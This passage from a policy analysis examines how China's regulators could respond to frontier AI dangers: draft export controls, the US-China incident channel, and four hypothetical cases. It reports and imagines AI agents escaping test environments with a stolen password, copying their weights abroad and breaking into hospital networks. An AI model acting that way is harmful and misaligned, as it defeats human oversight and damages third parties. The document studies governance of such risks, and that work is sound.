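| Hacking | Systems that often succeed at cyberattacks, escape from test environments or self-replication | Systems that find and exploit flaws in software |
| Training data | Models trained on "core data", whose leak could do particularly serious harm to the country | Models trained on "important data", a lower category |
| Agents | Frontier agents for critical infrastructure, core government work or the military | Other agents at the industry's frontier |
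| Detecting AI-made content | Very accurate detection of deepfakes in data that crosses China's border | Other advanced detection |
| Frontier models | No separate ban | Models that meet any of three thresholds |

The ministries gave the public a month to comment, so they could have issued the final catalogue at any time since mid-November. It is unclear whether they have, and a final version could differ from the October draft.

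### The three thresholds

A large model would fall under the frontier entry if it met any one of these conditions:

1. Its developer used at least 10^26 operations (single calculations) to train it.
2. It has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.
3. It has "global leading capability", which the draft explains as a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

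The licence would cover the model's weights and the knowledge needed to build it, such as saved versions from training, source code, model design and methods for training or running it faster.

The first threshold matches those in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and California's frontier AI law. The commerce ministry said it had referred to international practice. For now this threshold has no effect in China. ChinaTalk cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that the largest Chinese models took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the threshold.

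The second threshold suits Chinese models better. Chinese developers are short of computing power, so they often build models that use only a small part of their parameters at a time. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, to judge by its name, has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them for each token, a short piece of text. A common rule of thumb shows how much computing this saves:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training text

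Because the model uses only 95 billion parameters at a time, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. If it used all 2.4 trillion parameters, about seven trillion tokens would be enough. A threshold based only on computing would therefore miss some of China's largest models. But developers choose the parameter count, so a company could avoid the licence by building a model with just under two trillion.

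The third threshold is the vaguest. A model could qualify through overall performance, ability in a special field, frequency of use, safety, training efficiency or "others". The draft doesn't name a ranking to use, and existing rankings often disagree.

The next table applies the thresholds to three Chinese models, using figures from ChinaTalk and Colville.

| Model | 10^26 operations | Two trillion parameters | Global top ten | Result |
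|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | No | Yes, 2.8 trillion | Not needed | Controlled because of its size |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B (Alibaba) | No | Yes, 2.4 trillion | Not needed | Controlled because of its size |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | No | No | First in use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models | Controlled if the ministries accept OpenRouter's ranking |

The ministries would have little to control in Kimi K3, because the draft exempts technology that is already public and Moonshot AI published the model's weights in July. Any training methods the company has kept secret would still need a licence.

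The exemption gives developers a reason to publish large models before the catalogue becomes final. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, a system for running models more efficiently. Colville thinks DeepInfer could have counted as controlled technology because it supports DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The timing may be a coincidence.

### The proposed ban on dangerous systems

The ban on exporting hacking systems comes closest to addressing frontier risk. According to Colville, it covers AI with high success rates in writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping from sandboxes (closed test environments) and copying itself. TC260 had warned about similar behaviour a month earlier in version 3.0 of its framework, but an export ban would be binding and the framework isn't.

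The ban could also affect the publication of weights, which the CAC's filing system does not directly address. Publishing a model's weights is arguably a form of export, because anyone abroad can download them. The commerce ministry proposes "automatic licences" for companies that want to publish restricted technology, which suggests that it sees publication as export. A banned system could not get a licence. If the final catalogue keeps this approach, a company that found its new model could copy itself and escape from a sandbox would not be allowed to publish the weights. This would help prevent misuse in China as well as abroad.

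A control on models with certain abilities would depend on someone testing for those abilities first. A developer that tested thoroughly might discover that it could no longer publish its model, while a less careful competitor could publish a similar one and honestly say that it knew of no such abilities. The ministries could prevent this by requiring a standard test before every large release, which would also give them results they could compare across companies.

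The two entries on hacking would also be hard to tell apart. Security companies use AI to find flaws so they can repair them, and a system that is good at this is probably good at attacks too. One entry would let the company apply for a licence, and the other would forbid the sale.

Neither entry would stop a company from building such a system or using it in China. If the Hangzhou company's agents learned to copy themselves, its engineers could keep using them. If an agent then copied its own weights to a rented server abroad, the controlled technology would have left the country without anyone exporting it. The draft's registration duties apply to deals and transfers that people decide to make, and none clearly covers this case.

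### What companies must register

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register exports of any of the 40 technologies before proceeding, including exports they have started but not finished. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such an interim requirement and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

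A company must register if it:

- transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad;
- licenses the technology to someone abroad;
- comes under the ownership or control of a foreign entity; or
- does anything else that the commerce ministry later specifies.

The third case resembles the sale of Manus, a Chinese start-up that made AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. The commerce ministry looked into the deal, and the planning commission then led a security review that resulted in the deal's reversal. The planning commission therefore has stronger powers over AI companies than its coordinating role suggests, but it used them to prevent foreign ownership of a company. Under the new catalogue, the commerce ministry could require a licence for a similar sale even if the company had moved abroad.

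The registration form asks for the recipient, the type of technology, the user, the purpose and the level of secrecy. It also asks about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk says may mean publishing a model or sharing code within a group of companies.

If the Hangzhou company licensed a 2.5-trillion-parameter model to a firm in Singapore, the commerce ministry would learn that the model existed, who was getting it and what they planned to do with it. Those details do not include how the model behaved in safety tests or whether it had ever tried to escape. If the company kept the model at home, the ministry would learn nothing from registration. A ministry spokesperson said foreign companies could use frontier models through an API without a licence, so the company could also sell access abroad that way. It is less clear whether foreign companies could use a system on the banned list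 through an API.

Automatic licences might give the ministry more information. A company that wanted to publish the weights of a frontier model would have to report it first, which would give the government some warning of a release that nobody could later undo. But the spokesperson said companies would report and export immediately. Automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days, according to Colville, and China has no established procedure for technology. Ten days would be too short for a serious test of a model's ability to help with biological weapons, even if the ministry had the specialists. Colville expects the ministries to use the system mainly for monitoring, though it would also let them delay a release.

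### Protecting technology or preventing harm?

ChinaTalk sees the AI entries on frontier models, chip design and computing clusters as mainly meant to protect intellectual property, and those on training data, hacking and minority languages as mainly about state security. It places the controls on agents and the detection of AI-made content in between. The two purposes overlap in Chinese policy. In a 2020 speech, Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property was a matter of national security.

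The intellectual-property reading fits the frontier-model entry better. A model can qualify because many people use it or because its training was efficient, and neither makes it dangerous. It can also qualify by ranking among the ten safest models in the world. Restricting a model for being safe makes little sense if the ministries are worried about accidents, but it does if they want to keep valuable technology in China. The freedom to sell access through an API also supports this reading, because a foreign criminal can misuse a model without seeing its weights, whereas a foreign competitor would learn much less from an API than from the training code.

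The security reading fits the ban on hacking systems, though "security" here may mean keeping a useful weapon away from other countries. A government worried that a self-replicating system might escape would want to know where such systems were running in China, but the export catalogue does not require anyone to report this.

The draft therefore gives the commerce and science ministries responsibility for the transfer of frontier models but doesn't change who is responsible for their training and use in China. Domestic regulators could still use its thresholds. The industry and science ministries could add models above two trillion parameters to the list of projects that need an outside ethics review, or TC260 could require extra tests for them in the filing standard. The extra work would be manageable, since only four Chinese models released since mid-2024 had passed that size by October,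 according to ChinaTalk. More will follow, as Alibaba has promised models of five to ten trillion parameters.

### From Geneva to New York

A warning from one government to another might help against an agent that crosses a border by itself, whereas an export licence would not. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such warnings.

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they announced a new dialogue. Its first round took place in New York on 20 September, during wider trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI talks in one sentence at the end. Four days later, a commerce ministry spokesperson called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according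 to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

The table compares the two meetings, using Sheehan's list for 2024.

| | Geneva, May 2024 | New York, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Talks on AI alone | Eighth round of economic and trade talks |
| Head of the Chinese side | Foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania | Vice-Premier He Lifeng |
| Other Chinese bodies named | Science ministry, planning commission, CAC, industry ministry, Central Foreign Affairs Commission | None |
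| American side | National Security Council, State Department, Commerce Department | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer |

Sheehan had expected He to be Bessent's counterpart because the two already dealt with each other on economic matters. Sheehan thought the planning commission, which the vice-premier used to run, or the foreign ministry's arms control department might lead the delegation, with the CAC perhaps leading a working group on testing. None of these bodies appears in the two Chinese reports of the New York meeting, but officials from some of them may well have attended, since a vice-premier travels with other officials.

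The new arrangement is led by a Politburo member, who is more senior than his predecessor and can take a problem to the top leadership quickly. But as a trade negotiator he also has tariffs and soya beans to discuss, and the AI dialogue could suffer if the trade talks broke down. The 2024 delegation had less political influence, but it included the agencies that regulate and test AI.

### Shenzhen and the planned second round

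During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two countries agreed to hold another round of their dialogue in November and to establish "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House calls the dialogue's subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and announced that the leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese foreign ministry still called the dialogue the "China-US AI Dialogue".

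On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report by ChinaTechNews. The Chinese summary of the September agreement mentioned neither subject, so China had not publicly accepted this American agenda.

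Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

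The Chinese account was broader. Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That wording could cover a company's experimental agent as well as a missile system. Xi stated a principle but did not assign anyone to carry it out.

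The two leaders' trade agreements had moved further by then. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the Board of Trade they had set up after their May summit held its first meeting on 13 November, and its agriculture working group planned to meet for the first time soon.

A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, says that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the second round of the AI dialogue and were preparing for it under the trade mechanism. It is unclear whether the meeting took place. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese business publication Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). China would need to include the CAC or TC260 in that discussion, because they write the country's tests for public AI services.

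### Who would answer the call?

Neither government has publicly named anyone to run the incident channel. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements also didn't define a serious incident or explain what a government should do after a warning. Bessent's speech a week earlier didn't make clear whether the channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). The governments may have settled some of this privately.

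The case for a channel is strong. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American systems, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that it was not attacking. A quick, believable explanation through the channel could stop an accident from becoming a military crisis, even if the two countries agreed on nothing else about AI.

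If the Hangzhou company's agent got into an American hospital's network, a Chinese official could explain the incident only after hearing from the company, which decides for itself whether an incident is serious enough to report to the Chinese authorities. An American warning might reach He Lifeng's staff, who would then have to find out which company was responsible and which agency could make it switch the agent off.

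## Which agency would act on a frontier AI danger

An official who needed to switch off a dangerous AI agent would have to rely on laws written mainly for online content, network security and crime. The four hypothetical cases below, all involving the Hangzhou company, examine how far those laws apply. Each case covers who must be told about the danger, who could test the model, who could order a stop, and what the published texts leave unresolved. A secret instruction could change any of the answers.

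### Hypothetical case: an unreleased model evades its developer's controls

The company is testing a model that it has not offered to anyone. One night the model obtains an engineer's password, leaves its test environment and runs on the company's other servers until morning. It damages nothing and contacts nobody outside the company.

A company that finds a danger in a frontier model during research or internal use probably doesn't have to tell anyone. The generative AI measures exclude research and internal use, and the CAC's incident-reporting rules apply only after harm has happened. If the project is on the special list for ethics review, the company must send the science ministry a progress report, but it has until the following 31 March to do so.

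The company's own engineers could test the model. CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory could do it too, if the company invited them.

The company's ethics committee could suspend the project. If officials wanted to step in, their most useful provision would be Article 56 of the Cybersecurity Law (2016 numbering). Under it, a provincial or national department that finds a serious security risk in a network may summon the head of the company that runs the network, and the company must then remove the danger. The CAC, the industry ministry and the police could each use this article to make the company shut the model down and change its passwords. Using it to forbid further training would be harder, because the article is about networks.

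The Emergency Response Law gives broader power to the government handling an accident, which may restrict the use of equipment and halt business activities that could spread the harm. The law's definition of an emergency includes events that *may* cause serious harm to society, so the Zhejiang government could argue that a model out of control inside a company qualifies. That would be a bold reading, since officials have used the law for floods and factory explosions.

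Officials can use these powers only if they know about the escape, and no one is required to report it to them. The texts also don't say what should happen afterward, so the company can restart the model as soon as its own managers are satisfied.

### Hypothetical case: a public agent attacks real computer systems

Suppose the company has filed an agent service with the CAC and launched it. A customer asks the agent to compare suppliers' prices. One supplier's website blocks the agent, so it breaks into the server. From there it gets into a hospital's network and shuts down the appointment system.

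Chinese law covers this case best. The hospital has to report a serious incident within hours. The company's duty to report is less certain because its network is working normally. Article 14 of the generative AI measures requires a provider to report users who use its service to break the law, but this customer asked for something legal.

Once officials know of the danger, the Cybersecurity Law (Article 55 in the 2016 numbering) requires them to start their emergency plan immediately, investigate, and make network operators stop the harm from spreading. The article doesn't specify which authority must do this, but the CAC coordinates cybersecurity work and CNCERT exists to handle such incidents. The police could seize servers. Under Article 21 of the generative AI measures, the CAC could order the company to suspend the service if it found a serious violation or the company refused to correct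 one.

Investigators would first have to trace the attack to the company. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework has an appendix on agents that could help. According to OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, the appendix recommends that every agent have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, that a person approve risky operations, and that operators cancel an agent's credentials when they retire it. China also has a technical document on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026. If the agent carried such an identity, officials might find the company in minutes.

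The response is weakest after the shutdown. CNCERT could work out which servers the agent entered, but finding out why the model broke in, and whether it would do so again under new instructions, would take different skills. No published text specifies who must be satisfied on these questions before the service resumes. Suspending the company's service also would not have stopped the attack if the customer had downloaded the model's weights and run the agent on a private server.

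### Hypothetical case: a company plans to publish a model that is good at hacking

The company's next model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. The company plans to publish its weights in a week.

Under the commerce ministry's October announcement on exports, a developer probably has to register with the ministry before publishing an AI system. A ministry spokesperson justified the AI controls by citing the risk that non-state actors would attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). No other ministry has come as close to claiming responsibility for this danger in a binding document. But registration only informs the ministry, and the announcement doesn't clearly let it refuse. If the draft ban on exporting hacking systems takes effect unchanged,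 the ministry could treat the publication as illegal.

Nobody has a duty to test the model before then. The Ministry of State Security may be the most capable tester, since it already helps test AI for cyber vulnerabilities. But it is also an intelligence service, so it might prefer to keep a newly discovered flaw for its own use rather than have it repaired.

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, which appeared in July 2026, imagines almost exactly this case. The title refers to Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic whose hacking ability alarmed the White House. The newsletter's writers describe three possible outcomes when a Chinese laboratory builds an equally capable model:

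- The laboratory publishes the weights as usual, and the government tightens its rules afterwards.
- Ministries and large state companies get access first, so they can repair their own systems, and the public gets a restricted version later.
- The government keeps the full model for itself.

The writers disagree about which outcome is most likely. Three put the chance of the first at 20, 35 and 45 percent. The fourth, Irene Zhang, thinks secrecy is the most likely, at 45 percent. These are informed guesses made before the export controls, but their spread shows that the published rules leave the question largely open.

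One of the writers, Aqib, expects that a developer would tell regulators about such a model and wait for informal approval before releasing it, because it would fear a crackdown after a hasty release. That is plausible, and the conversation might matter more than any of the provisions above. But the company has no duty to approach regulators, and no rule specifies which one to contact. In two of the newsletter's three stories, the regulator is the CAC.

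### Hypothetical case: a model gives substantial help with a biological weapon

Here the law depends on how the company learns of the danger.

Suppose a user asks the company's chatbot how to make a virus spread more easily and mentions a railway station. Under Article 9 of the Counter-Terrorism Law, anyone who discovers suspected terrorist activity must report it promptly to the police or another relevant department. Article 14 of the generative AI measures also requires the company to keep the records, report to the authorities and act against the user, for example by ending the service. The police can then arrest the user. The main uncertainty is whether the company notices the conversation.

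Now suppose the company's own testers find, in an experiment, that the model gives biology students much of the help they would otherwise need from an experienced virologist. Nobody has committed a crime or damaged a network, and the company doesn't have to tell any agency. It could launch the chatbot with a filter and pass the filing tests, which don't measure this ability.

The Biosecurity Law bans the development of biological weapons and requires ministries to list the organisms, toxins, equipment and technologies that could be used to make such weapons. A ministry might try to add certain AI models to such a list, though the law was written with laboratories in mind. Many of the people who could judge a model's answers work for the health and agriculture authorities, neither of which signed the generative AI measures.

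The CAC could probably find grounds to suspend the chatbot if it were already public, but if the weights were public, no agency could do much except watch for people trying to use them.

### What each agency can do

The table combines the cases with the powers described in earlier sections. "Duty" means a published text requires the agency to act or, in the information column, requires companies or others to report to it. "Power" means the agency could act but doesn't have to. "None" means no published text or credible account of such a role turned up, though a secret arrangement is possible.

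| Agency | Mandate that names frontier risk | Information | Testing | Halting | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC, with TC260 and CNCERT | None that assigns the risk | Duty: filings, network incidents | Power: public services | Power: public services | Duty: network incidents |
| Industry ministry | None that assigns the risk | Duty: flaws in network products | Power: through CAICT, if developers agree | Power: network risks, data-centre licences | Duty: network incidents in telecoms |
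| Science ministry | None | Duty: listed research projects | None | Power: projects with state funding | None |
| Public security ministry | None | Duty: suspected terrorism, network filings | Power: network security | Power: criminal cases, network risks | Duty: crimes |
| Planning commission | None that assigns the risk | None | None of its own | Power: foreign takeovers | None |
| Commerce ministry | Draft only, for exports | Duty: exports of listed technologies | None | Draft power over exports | None |
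| Ministry of State Security | None | None | Power: cyber vulnerabilities | Power: state security cases | Duty: state security cases |
| Provincial and city governments | None | Duty: emergencies in their area | None | Power: activities that could spread harm | Duty: emergencies in their area |

The entry for the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry is "none that assigns the risk" because their May 2026 joint policy on agents names "operational loss of control" as a danger but leaves most of the work of dealing with it to developers and users.

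The testing column contains no duties. This is probably the most serious gap, because an agency can't sensibly use the powers in the halting column without knowing what a model can do. The halting column has many entries, but nearly all of them depend on a public service, an export, a suspect or a network fault. The exception is the emergency power of local governments, whose officials have no known ability to judge a model.

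### Is the CAC becoming the owner?

This evidence could support three conclusions. The most favourable to the present system is that the CAC is gradually taking on frontier risk and that the gaps are temporary. Sheehan provides much of the evidence for this view, though he doesn't argue all of it himself. He writes that over about two years the CAC and the bodies under it have begun to target, in addition to content, psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the practical risks of agents. He also thinks that TC260's new AI safety working group, WG9, is likely to become central to how China understands and handles frontier risks.

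The CAC can turn warnings into rules through TC260's standards. According to OhmyNews, TC260 brought together 26 research institutes, universities and companies to write version 3.0 of the framework, which has five grades of risk. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the CAC's own data and technology support centre helped write it, so some of the knowledge is inside the CAC.

The CAC gained another source of information in June 2026, when it opened a platform where the public can report violations involving AI, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026). The guide, written for lawyers, describes the CAC as playing "the central coordinating role" among AI regulators. An engineer who knew that the Hangzhou company was hiding an escape could use the platform, although the escape might not violate any rule.

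The best reply comes from inside the CAC's own system, from Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the support centre. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of CNR, China's national radio, he says that China urgently needs regular expert testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. He also wants better coordination where AI risks cross into fields such as data security. These are fairly conventional problems, and a body that still lacks routine tests for them is some way from being able to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

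Li Yangchun, a researcher at the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write the framework, described to CNR a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties check the results and regulators do spot checks. That would be a good design for frontier testing too. But the framework makes companies mainly responsible for safety, while government departments write rules, set standards and monitor. It does not give regulators the right to spot-check unreleased models.

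The argument that the CAC is becoming the owner of frontier AI risk is therefore strongest for public agents, where it already has filings, incident reports and the power to suspend. In the first case above, the CAC would need a legal change before it could take on that role, however good WG9's standards were.

### Does anyone own it now?

A second view is that no agency owns frontier risk because the CAC's mandate is content, the industry ministry's is industry, and the police's is crime. This view is also a reconstruction, but several authors hold parts of it. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Zou and colleagues that finds an emphasis on content safety throughout China's AI rules. Legal 500 points out that China has fitted AI into its existing administrative system instead of giving it to one specialised regulator.

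Aqib writes in ChinaTalk that the Chinese government doesn't seem to monitor model releases for cyber or biological capabilities. He cites two powerful open models, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which their developers released without any visible close scrutiny. These releases would have been an obvious time for an agency to act if it considered itself responsible for the risks of publishing weights.

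One reply is that the commerce ministry has begun to require registration since Aqib wrote in July. Another is that mandates in China often grow from practice, as the CAC's did when it moved from news feeds to generative AI. A third is that an agency with a mandate for network security can deal with an AI agent that attacks a hospital even if its founding documents don't mention frontier AI.

The third reply is that an agency might already have the job without the public knowing. Irene Zhang expects officials and companies to negotiate over frontier capabilities mostly in private. She points out that China kept its early nuclear and satellite programmes secret for years, and that a frontier model would be easier to hide than a mine or a factory. A secret assignment can't be ruled out, but it doesn't help a developer that has to decide whom to call in an emergency unless the government has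 told the developer about it.

The second view best fits the published record for unreleased models and for biological capabilities that a company finds in its own tests. It is overstated if it means that nobody would respond to a serious public accident.

### Would an order from the top be enough?

On the third view, no single agency is responsible for all of frontier AI risk, and none needs to be, because the Party leadership can assign a task to any agency within hours and the agencies together have most of the necessary powers. This view is also a reconstruction, since no author cited here defends it in full.

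Past interventions are good evidence that the leadership can act quickly and without a new law. Singer and Sheehan recall that during the technology crackdown, the authorities suspended the payments company Ant Group's share sale at the last minute and destroyed much of the private tutoring industry. After DeepSeek's success in 2025, officials in Zhejiang reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's managers and told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Some employees reportedly handed over their passports. A government that can do this to a leading AI company could presumably get it to stop a training run.

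In his July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference, quoted by ChinaTalk, Xi Jinping repeated his call for monitoring and emergency response, and for AI that "always remains under human control". Earlier in the year, several agencies quickly issued sensible warnings about the OpenClaw agent, although no single agency was in charge.

Some scholarship supports keeping responsibilities flexible. In an article cited by Zhang and colleagues, Xue Lan and two co-authors argue that bureaucratic regulators inherently struggle to keep up with fast technological change, and they propose matching different regulatory tools to different kinds of risk. Their argument suggests that giving the whole problem to one ministry could slow the response, though it isn't a case for leaving the problem without an owner.

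In all these examples, the leadership could see what was happening. Ant's share sale had a published date, DeepSeek was famous, and anyone could download OpenClaw. But the leadership might never hear about a model that escaped human control inside a company.

The leadership would also need advice it could trust. Lily, another writer for the newsletter, worries that everyone with enough technical knowledge to brief the government also has a stake in the AI race. A company's experts might play down an incident at their own company to protect a launch, or exaggerate one at a rival. Independent testers who already knew the model would be the obvious remedy.

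Shared responsibility could produce too much caution as well as too little. In ChinaTalk's second story, which is fictional, officials told to evaluate a powerful model before release keep evaluating it because none of them wants to be blamed for what happens afterwards. They finally allow its release when American models pull further ahead. Real officials have the same incentive to delay. Without an agreed standard for when a model is safe enough, the decision would depend on whether officials were more afraid at the time of being blamed or of falling behind American models.

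The third view is therefore much more convincing about halting than about information and testing.

### What the scholars' draft laws would change

Chinese scholars have proposed several AI laws that could fill some of these gaps. None has any legal force. Legal 500 summarises the two best known:

- The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, led the work on a Model Artificial Intelligence Law. It would create a dedicated AI regulator, set special duties for foundation models and require licences for high-risk AI activities.
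- Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law wrote a draft that would regulate AI according to risk, with stricter governance of advanced systems and fuller rules on who pays for harm.

The CASS proposal would supply more of what a risk owner needs. It would give one body a mandate and, through licences, the power to halt. It would also provide some information: Zhang and colleagues note that providers would have to assess risks before and during deployment and maintain a "safety risk management system". It wouldn't by itself create the capacity to test. Whether it helped in the first hypothetical case would depend on whether a developer needed the licence before training or only before launch. Its value would also depend on whether the regulator counted a general-purpose model as high-risk before anyone had chosen a use for it.

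The university draft could also give an agency a mandate, if the final text named the one that would supervise advanced systems. Its liability rules would give companies a reason to test more carefully, because they would have to pay for attacks by their AI agents. But liability applies only after the harm is done, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

A national AI authority is the most ambitious of these ideas. The Hangzhou company would know whom to call, and the authority could hire biologists and security researchers without having to fit them into a content regulator. But it would be hard to set up, because the CAC and the industry and science ministries would all have to give up or share powers. When these agencies competed over a safety institute in 2024, the government avoided choosing between them by creating a network. If filing, standards and police work stayed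 where they are now, a new authority would be one more body to consult in an emergency.

An easier alternative would be a law that names the CAC as the lead agency for frontier risk and requires CAICT and the state laboratories to test for it. This would be faster, but with some loss of independence and expertise. It seems the more realistic choice, given how long comprehensive legislation has taken.

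### Where the legislation stands

China still has no general AI law, and the government hasn't published an official draft. The State Council included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. Singer and Sheehan say China then delayed the law during its push to catch up with American companies and chose instead to adjust its existing rules step by step.

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, included AI in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, according to Legal 500, but in March 2026 its Standing Committee promised only to "strengthen research" on AI legislation, CGTN (2026) reported. In the same work report, the committee said it would write several other laws that year, including a financial law and one against cross-border corruption, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). The justice minister, He Rong,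 also spoke of speeding up research.

The language became stronger in the autumn. According to Caixin, Wang Ruomeng of the planning commission said on 3 November that China would accelerate "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, along with laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. He also promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI. If "life cycle" includes training and internal use, those standards could cover the period that the CAC's measures leave out.

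On the right to information, Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese report on the same press conference, adds that Wang said developers and operators should be open about safety risks, incidents and security flaws. A law could turn this into a duty to report the escape in the first case. But Wang also promised companies transition periods and sandboxes, which let them try things out under relaxed rules. The report doesn't say which agency would receive the disclosures.

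The fact that the planning commission made this announcement suggests that it will have a large part in shaping the law. This fits its reported role as coordinator and may mean a lighter law than the CAC would have written alone. Some people close to the industry also support a law. Zhang and colleagues cite a *Science* article, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that praises China's openness to innovation but calls for a single AI law to make the rules clearer.

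Scholars keep drafting versions of a general AI law, including a Zhejiang University proposal that Caixin reported on in October 2026. An official draft would still have to go through the State Council and then, normally, several readings in the legislature, so a general law is unlikely to help with any danger that appears in the next year.

### Making safety policies compulsory

The proposal by Zhang and colleagues could take effect sooner, because it would make frontier safety policies and tests for dangerous capabilities a condition of CAC filing. The change would have two parts:

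1. The company already keeps documents on its training data and its plans for monitoring. It would add a safety policy that names several thresholds of dangerous capability *above* the current model's level, and says what the company will do when a later model reaches each one.
2. The company already tests its model for 31 risks. It would add tests for catastrophic ones, perhaps the set developed by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and report the results.

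The most useful feature is planning for the next threshold before reaching it. If the Hangzhou company has already decided what to do with a model that can hack into hospitals, it won't have to improvise when it finds that it has built one. Regulators would have to decide whether companies set their own thresholds, as in California, or the government sets them. Companies know their models better, but they have an interest in setting the thresholds high.

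The proposal would mainly supply information. It would also provide part of the testing, though the developer would do much of it, and give the CAC a clear reason to refuse a launch. It wouldn't make any agency responsible for frontier AI risk or require anyone to respond to an accident. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the policies work only for dangers that somebody has thought of and can measure, that companies may under-report, and that government tests can become rigid.

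A case abroad shows why such policies would have to be compulsory. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first such policy, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It argued that one company pausing on its own would not solve the problem. A regulator can answer that objection, at least within one country, by binding all developers.

Filing would still come too late in the first hypothetical case. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers set points at which they will re-evaluate a model, which can include stages of development or amounts of training computation as well as launch. A similar Chinese rule could require the Hangzhou company to test its model at such points and send the results to the CAC before letting engineers use it. As with the draft laws, this would need a change to the exemption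 for research and internal use.

Under the code, reporting a serious incident also does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. China would do well to copy this provision. The engineers who find the model running on the wrong servers will have to persuade their managers to tell a regulator that can suspend the company's products, and the managers will want to know how reporting would affect the company.
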